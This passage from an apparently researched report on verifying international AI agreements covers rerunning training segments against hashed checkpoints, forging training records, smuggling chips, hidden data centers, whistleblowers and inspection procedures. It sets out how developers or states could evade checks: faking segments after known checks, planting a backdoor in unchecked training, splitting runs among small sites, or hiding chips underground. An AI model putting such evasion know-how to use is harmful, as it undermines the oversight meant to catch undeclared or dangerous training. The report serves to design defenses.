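2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete intermediate version of the model, and hands over its hash.
3. Inspectors pick some segments at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
4. The developer supplies the files for those segments, and inspectors check them against the hashes.
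5. Inspectors repeat the training in each segment and compare the result with the declared checkpoint at its end.

A checkpoint is a long list of numbers, so inspectors can calculate the distance between two of them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a prototype for checking scientists' training runs, define the error of a segment as

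error = distance from the rerun's end to the declared end ÷ distance from the start to the rerun's end

Suppose the rerun ends 100 units from the starting checkpoint and 0.5 units from the declared ending checkpoint. The error is 0.5 percent, so inspectors who accept up to 5 percent would pass the segment. If the developer had skipped the training and submitted the starting checkpoint again as the ending one, the rerun would still end 100 units away from it, and the error would be 100 percent.

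Honestly declared segments have some error too, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so it is rounded to −65,504 and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different GPUs add in different orders. In one small calculation with a true answer of 0.002, an Nvidia A100 gave the right result and an L40S gave 0. Such differences can accumulate over a training run.

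Badash and colleagues worked out how three Nvidia chip designs order and round their additions. They then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, exactly on an ordinary processor in every test. Inspectors who could do this for a whole segment of training would need to allow almost no difference between their results and the declared ones. But a large training run also adds up results from thousands of chips, and reproducing one chip's multiplications does not reveal the order of those additions.

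Both sides should agree on the tolerance in advance. Otherwise inspectors could tighten it until an honest segment failed, or a developer could argue for loosening it until a false one passed. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a method for AI systems whose output varies from run to run, in which the parties fix the measure of difference and its largest acceptable value when they commit to the work.

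### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n checks find at least one false segment is therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a developer declares a 90-day training run on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, with a checkpoint every hour. It skips 10 percent of the 2,160 segments, invents their checkpoints and uses the chips for something else. This frees about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. Inspectors who repeat 29 segments chosen at random, only 1.3 percent of the training, have a 95 percent chance of catching the developer.

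| Share of segments that are false | 10 checked | 29 checked | 299 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, but it rises quickly as the false share falls. If the false share is 1 percent, inspectors need 299 checks for the same 95 percent chance, which means repeating 14 percent of the training. Saving a checkpoint every six minutes would cut that to 1.4 percent, but the developer would have to store 21,600 checkpoints, or about 43,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

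A single false segment will usually go undetected. In the *SciCheck* experiments, the chance of selecting a particular segment to check was between 1.5 and 12 percent. This matters if a little training can do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase triggers.

The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments inspectors will choose. To save storage, inspectors might choose segments after each stage of training and let the developer delete the other checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the developer knows there will be ten checks in total, it can safely fake everything after the tenth.

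### The proposals of 2023

Shavit proposed using recomputation to enforce rules on large training runs. He started from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which a developer proves that it trained a model by letting others rerun parts of the training. Enforcing rules is harder than proving who trained a model, because a developer that breaks a rule can base a forgery on the genuine training record and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than it used on the training.

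His design also takes evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of a model in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every stored hash, the developer would have to produce a training history that results in the copied part of the model. A copy that fitted none of the declared histories would be evidence of undeclared training, like the residues in North Korea's glove boxes that did not fit its declared campaign.

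Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide with a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. By his count, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year and that owners cannot disable the software without leaving signs of tampering. Many chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. He left the central problem, how to make a training record that is impractical to forge, to later research.

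Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A forger could choose a starting point close to the finished model, or arrange the data so that training leads to that model. In their scheme, a hash of the dataset determines both the starting point and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so a forger cannot easily fit the data and the starting point to each other.

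The researchers also found a trace in the checkpoints that fades as training continues, much as radioactivity decays. A language model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has not trained on. This advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. In a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, the researchers could match checkpoints to the data used just before each one. When they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, the trace of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. Fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones lacked the normal pattern. The new tests would use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any reruns.

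The memory test works only for declared data, because inspectors cannot test for text they do not have. When the researchers added undeclared text to one segment, the test did not detect it. An unusually large change in the parameters revealed the extra text, and a rerun confirmed it. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would have gone undetected.

The scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer has to commit to the training data before those attempts exist.

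### Prototypes and designs since then

Nguyen and colleagues tested recomputation on 1,620 training runs of small models. Some runs were honest. In the others, the developer tampered with the updates to the model, corrupted the data, or faked the last part of the run. Rerunning ten segments of 50 training steps caught every run with tampered updates or corrupted data, because both kinds of cheating changed every segment. Runs with a faked last part escaped detection about as often as the formula predicts.

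| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted to pass, at most | Actually passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the ten reruns missed the fake part. In the other, inspectors drew a segment that the developer had partly computed, and its error of 58 percent was within the 65 percent tolerance. The tolerance was this loose because the researchers set it at ten times the largest error in their own honest reruns, which varied a lot for this model.

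The full system still rejected 4.4 percent of the honest image-classifier runs, but none of the honest runs for the other two types of model. At that 4.4 percent rate, an agency that checked 200 honest runs a year would wrongly reject about nine.

The ten reruns took less than 1.5 seconds, but the complete check used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the inspector trained a full reference model. The inspector used this model to set the tolerance and to run a statistical test on the developer's records. The test added little because it could hardly distinguish faked records from honest ones if the forger had copied real values.

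The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be two million times larger. The researchers also did not test records forged to survive a rerun, though earlier work had shown that such forgery is possible.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a much more ambitious system, which has not been built, for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The developer would hash intermediate results at every training step, and an auditor could then demand proof for randomly chosen steps.

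They estimate that this would add an overhead of 2 to 10 percent to training, mostly because the chips would have to do their additions in a fixed order. The estimate leaves out the overhead of the proofs themselves. They say that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported an overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself for earlier kinds of proof. The new design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), though leading developers increasingly rely on both.

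Other prototypes check the type of work without rerunning it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method that scores each stretch of current by how badly it fits the declared work. It reports a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent for a chip generating text, although the test recordings were short. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and other work, such as training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so no cutoff separates the two completely.

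### Why files are easier to forge than isotopes

A state cannot easily change the isotopes in plutonium it has already made, and laboratories could date the paper of South Africa's logbooks. A developer, however, can rewrite a log or a checkpoint in moments and give it any date, and the new file will look as genuine as the old one. Inspectors therefore need to receive the hashes during training and keep them out of the developer's control, because a developer that held the only copies of the hashes could replace them along with the files.

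A hash that inspectors received in March proves that the file existed in March, but not that any chip did the training the file describes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent witness, a developer could submit consistent records of computing that never took place. They propose that the auditor install its own device to record hashes of the data passing between servers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly aims to link each pass of data through a model to particular hardware and a particular time.

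In the current version of *SciCheck*, a developer could also commit to segments from one training run and submit a model from another. Inspectors could prevent this by checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the submitted model.

Digital evidence has advantages over dust, because inspectors can copy it perfectly and test it again years later with new methods. Shavit notes that a developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests inspectors will use, and that inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

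But even a perfect record covers only one training run. In the distillation example, inspectors could rerun every segment of the declared model's training and find no errors. Their best clue would be another model's outputs in the training data, and they could ask where those came from. Shavit concedes that publishing training records would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

Baker and colleagues suggest combining reruns of declared jobs with a compute balance, which checks whether the jobs' compute adds up to the total estimated from sensors. The balance would still cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

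### How soon rival states could rely on this

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of partial reruns as medium and gives a range of one to five years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for chips designed for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Baker's optimistic view that, with some preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed.

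Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they think states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers have not yet built many of the devices or tested them against serious attacks.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes checks on finished models in use as the more practical starting point. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers despite numerical noise. The report lists evidence about training as a direction for future research and describes many of the approaches as not yet ready for large-scale use.

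The disagreement is partly about what counts as ready. A proof of concept can show that an honest developer is able to produce valid records with tolerable overhead. A government would also want to know that a hostile intelligence service could not forge them, and researchers can learn this only by trying to break the system.

Rival states would also need somewhere to do the reruns, because developers will not hand their models and data to a foreign government. Shavit suggests a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. It would have to reproduce training done on the developer's own hardware, and he expects it could be quite difficult to maintain.

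Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest methods to introduce. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Iraq's nuclear program employed thousands, yet inspectors had been in the country for four years before Hussein Kamel defected. A secret training run might involve far fewer people.

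## Undeclared data centers, access and disputed findings

Reruns and power recordings test computing on chips inspectors already know about. To check whether a declaration is complete, inspectors also have to look for undeclared chips and buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that this is easier for compute than for data or algorithms, because large-scale AI development needs big clusters of hardware.

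How large a hidden site must be to matter depends on the rule it would break. This table assumes, as before, 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 40 percent utilization and 1.4 kilowatts per working chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 289 days | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 289 days |
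| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that sites with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s are still mostly detectable, but that the search becomes intractable as sites get smaller. A violator could therefore divide a training run among many small sites. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at splitting runs this way, so inspectors need to track chips as well as buildings.

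### Chip records and smuggling

Since so few companies make advanced AI chips, their sales records are a natural place to start. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors collect several years of records from manufacturers and distributors. Its drafters argue that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could then calculate

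chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

This balance would have to be very accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If 1 percent of them were missing, those 202,000 chips would be enough for two sites of 100,000 chips each.

Current records are much less accurate than that. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

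Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Nobody knows what share of the smuggling these cases represent. The total would be 375,000 if they represent 80 percent of it, and 1.2 million if they represent 25 percent. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI got a median of about 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, and its median is about 700,000. The two medians are close, but each estimate has a roughly tenfold range, and both use some of the same press reports.

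Online listings also give rough evidence of chip stocks. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but dealers can advertise chips they don't have.

Inspectors would get a poor picture of China's computing power from records of legal sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. If that figure and Epoch AI's median are both right, records of legal sales cover about 40 percent of China's foreign computing power. Across Epoch AI's full range, the share could be from 22 to 61 percent.

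The gap also appears in the records of single companies. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may be in storage or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China.

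Customs data offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although customs offices sometimes classify or value the same goods differently.

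No agreement requires China to declare these chips, so holding them does not amount to a false declaration, and selling them is legal in China. An honest Chinese declaration would include chips that American records place in Malaysia. An agreement would probably need to rule out punishment for chips in the opening inventory, or owners would have a reason to leave them out.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its response to a trusted server, a method described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within a 4-millisecond round trip is at most 400 kilometers from the server. Its owner can delay the response but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone steals the chip's secret key. A chip in a hidden cluster would not respond, so inspectors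 would know that it was missing but not where it was.

Foreign sales records don't cover chips a country makes itself. For China, this gap is small for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Inspectors would need access to chip factories to close it.

### Electricity, images and heat

A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in public satellite images. According to the draft treaty, governments are also likely to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 7,000 chips. An inspectorate could visit that many, but the estimate covers only buildings labeled as data centers. *Verification methods for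 international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a violator could put its chips inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would look normal.

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that house about 3 million frontier chips, 15 percent of the world's total. It looked for large, visible sites, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hard to find. The best visual clue is cooling equipment, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can show whether a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, as it may if it is full of constantly running chips. They could help inspectors choose which buildings to visit, but a steady temperature does not show what kind of computing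 happens inside.

Hiding a data center from satellites makes it harder to build. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. But the builders would need pressure vessels from a small group of manufacturers and a cable-laying ship whose movements are publicly tracked. An underground site in a mine would be much easier to maintain, but its builders would have to disguise the excavation. Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting either kind of site during construction.

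### People who would know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting construction crews or suppliers. A hidden data center would add electricians, guards, purchasing staff and the people who deliver the chips. Any of them might reveal the site, even if it were too small for satellites to pick out.

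Employees would need a safe way to report false declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectorate, all for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. There they could check the employer's declaration against what they know. Financial rewards have worked in domestic law. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, a US investment bank. But a government that hides a site can also imprison people who talk about it. If AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people may know about such sites.

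### What access would have to include

If military sites were exempt from inspection, a violator could put its chips on a military base. North Korea refused inspection in 1993 on the grounds that the sites were military, and an AI agreement would have to reject that reason in advance. Inspectors would first check only whether a suspected site contained a data center, which would be obvious from inside. They could walk through the larger rooms with escorts while the hosts covered screens and unrelated equipment. They would leave if they found no data center. Otherwise, they would count the chips, record the serial numbers and check how much power the site could draw.

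Companies would also worry about exposing their models and code. Lawfare recommends privacy-preserving cryptography, which includes zero-knowledge proofs. These methods must be implemented securely, and Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of Intel and AMD processors. The cryptography also protects only the contents of the computers, so the host would still have to let inspectors into the building.

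One visit isn't enough, because trucks can remove racks of chips before inspectors arrive and return them afterward. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with a similar problem at missile factories by allowing continuous monitoring. American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into AI companies. Most of these companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so auditors would have plenty to examine. They would learn much about declared laboratories but could easily miss a separate secret one.

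The agreement also has to require operators to preserve records before any dispute begins, since chips keep no lasting trace of past work. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive user data for perhaps only days. That protects privacy, but the data would be gone if inspectors took a month to notice a problem. Delivery records, serial numbers, building plans and power readings are less sensitive, so operators could keep them for years. A formal query should automatically stop the deletion of anything related to it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it, so cost is no obstacle.

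### From a discrepancy to a finding

Suppose a manufacturer's records show that it delivered 20,000 chips to a company. The company declares all of them at one site, but inspectors count 14,000 there. A procedure for resolving the discrepancy could have five steps.

| Step | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Inspectorate staff | A gap larger than the agreed error, or a tip that passes initial checks |
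| Explanation | The declarer answers; staff assess it | Places, dates and serial numbers that inspectors can check |
| Further measurement | Head of inspections | An explanation that fails a check or cannot be checked |
| Access request | Director; a large majority of the board can block it | Reasonable suspicion about a particular place, with some verified evidence |
| Finding | A separate panel on the facts; the board on consequences | Strong evidence from at least two independent sources for a finding of falsehood |

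The company might say that 6,000 chips are at a repair firm. Inspectors would ask for the serial numbers, compare them with the repair firm's books and look for the chips there. If they found only 4,000 and electricity records pointed to an undeclared warehouse, they could ask to enter it. Finding the other 2,000 running there would show that the declaration was false. If inspectors never found those 2,000, they could show only that the numbers didn't match.

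A single alarm should be enough to justify a query but not an accusation, because false alarms will be common. Suppose sensors check 1,000 honest sites every week and wrongly flag 1 percent of them. That produces about ten false alarms a week, so even if one more site is cheating and sets off the alarm every week, only about one alarm in eleven will be real.

The deadlines have to be shorter than in nuclear disputes because a hidden site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the company had two weeks to answer and inspectors then took a month to check, the run would be over before anyone asked for access. Staff should therefore start measuring while they wait for the answer.

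Baker and colleagues also consider an emergency pause, in which the owner turns off suspected clusters during the investigation. At their assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. The board should have to approve a pause, and should require stronger evidence for it than for a visit. A pause wouldn't affect chips that inspectors haven't found.

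If a state refuses access, the board should find that it broke the access rules and that inspectors could not verify its declaration. Baker and colleagues note that the agreement could instead treat a refusal as a sign of a substantive violation. That would be a stronger deterrent, but unfair to a state with good reason to fear an attack.

Outside tips can be forged, as the letters about uranium from Niger were, so staff who are not running the investigation should check them. They should record who supplied the material and how that person got it, ask for the original files, and then look for details that are hard to forge. Serial numbers are especially useful because inspectors can compare them with the manufacturer's confidential records. Photographs are weaker evidence now that AI can generate them, but inspectors can compare the buildings in them with satellite images from the same date.

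Agreement between two governments adds little if both got the story from the same informant. An authenticated tip could justify a query or further measurement. It should support an access request only if inspectors have confirmed part of it themselves, and it should never be enough for a finding. The accused state should see enough of the evidence to answer it, with the informant's identity removed.

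### Designs for an inspectorate

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of news, patents, shipping data and other open sources as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by companies as medium, and a mandatory inventory of all hardware at each data center as low because no authority exists to demand it. These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how well it would catch a violator. The inventory is the most useful of the three for checking whether a declaration is complete, because it gives inspectors specific numbers to test.

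Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47 percent of the time. They propose a new organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation. They argue that states have historically not requested challenge inspections of a violator that a great power protects.

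This solves a political problem, but given the false-alarm calculation, an anomaly should probably trigger a query first. Their data also cover what treaties contained but not which arrangements caught violators. Staffing would be difficult too. They put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

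Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. To find hidden clusters, they would rely more on tracking random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular approval. This would make a hidden cluster useless, but it would also let whoever controls the approvals shut down a country's computers.

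The layers are not fully independent. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once, which would bring the combined chance much closer to 50 percent. Chip tracking is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone talking.

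These proposals could be combined. Krawec's database needs no treaty and could start now, the Uppsala proposal provides an organization, and Baker and colleagues provide most of the technical methods. None of them specifies how much evidence each step of a dispute would require.

### Objections from arms control

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programs inside a state stay civilian, whereas arms-control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with limits they have accepted. An agreement between the United States and China would be the second kind. The IAEA's last resort is the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, so the likely penalty for cheating would be that the other side stops complying. The inspectorate's findings would still matter, because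 they would help each government decide whether the other had cheated.

Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking. Opponents of an agreement can always say that a rival has a data center nobody has found, and no inspectorate can prove them wrong. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives an example from 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. He argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

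Governments could decide in advance how much undeclared computing they can tolerate. They might require a 90 percent chance of finding a site of 10,000 chips within six months. In that time the site could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and governments could judge whether a rival's secret run of that size would be dangerous. If it would, they need a stricter agreement or better detection. If not, the possibility of such a site is a poor reason to reject the agreement.

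Daley mainly argues that better verification can make agreement harder. The records that reassure one side also reveal the other side's secrets, and better analysis provides more reassurance but also reveals more secrets. If states limit what they reveal, opponents can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access. Cryptographic tests ease this problem but do not remove it, because inspectors need more information when a result is ambiguous. Daley also concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept monitoring.

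States may also refuse to declare sites that an enemy could bomb. The 2025 attacks on Iran, which began the day after the IAEA Board's finding against it, make this fear hard to dismiss. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection reduce the risk. But both countries could threaten nuclear retaliation, which most states that host AI chips cannot do. Declaring the largest data centers would reveal little that satellites don't already show.

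Inspectors could reduce the danger by keeping exact locations from other governments and publishing only national totals. States could also bury data centers for protection, if they declared the sites first and let inspectors watch the construction. Neither measure would protect a state if someone stole the inspectorate's files.
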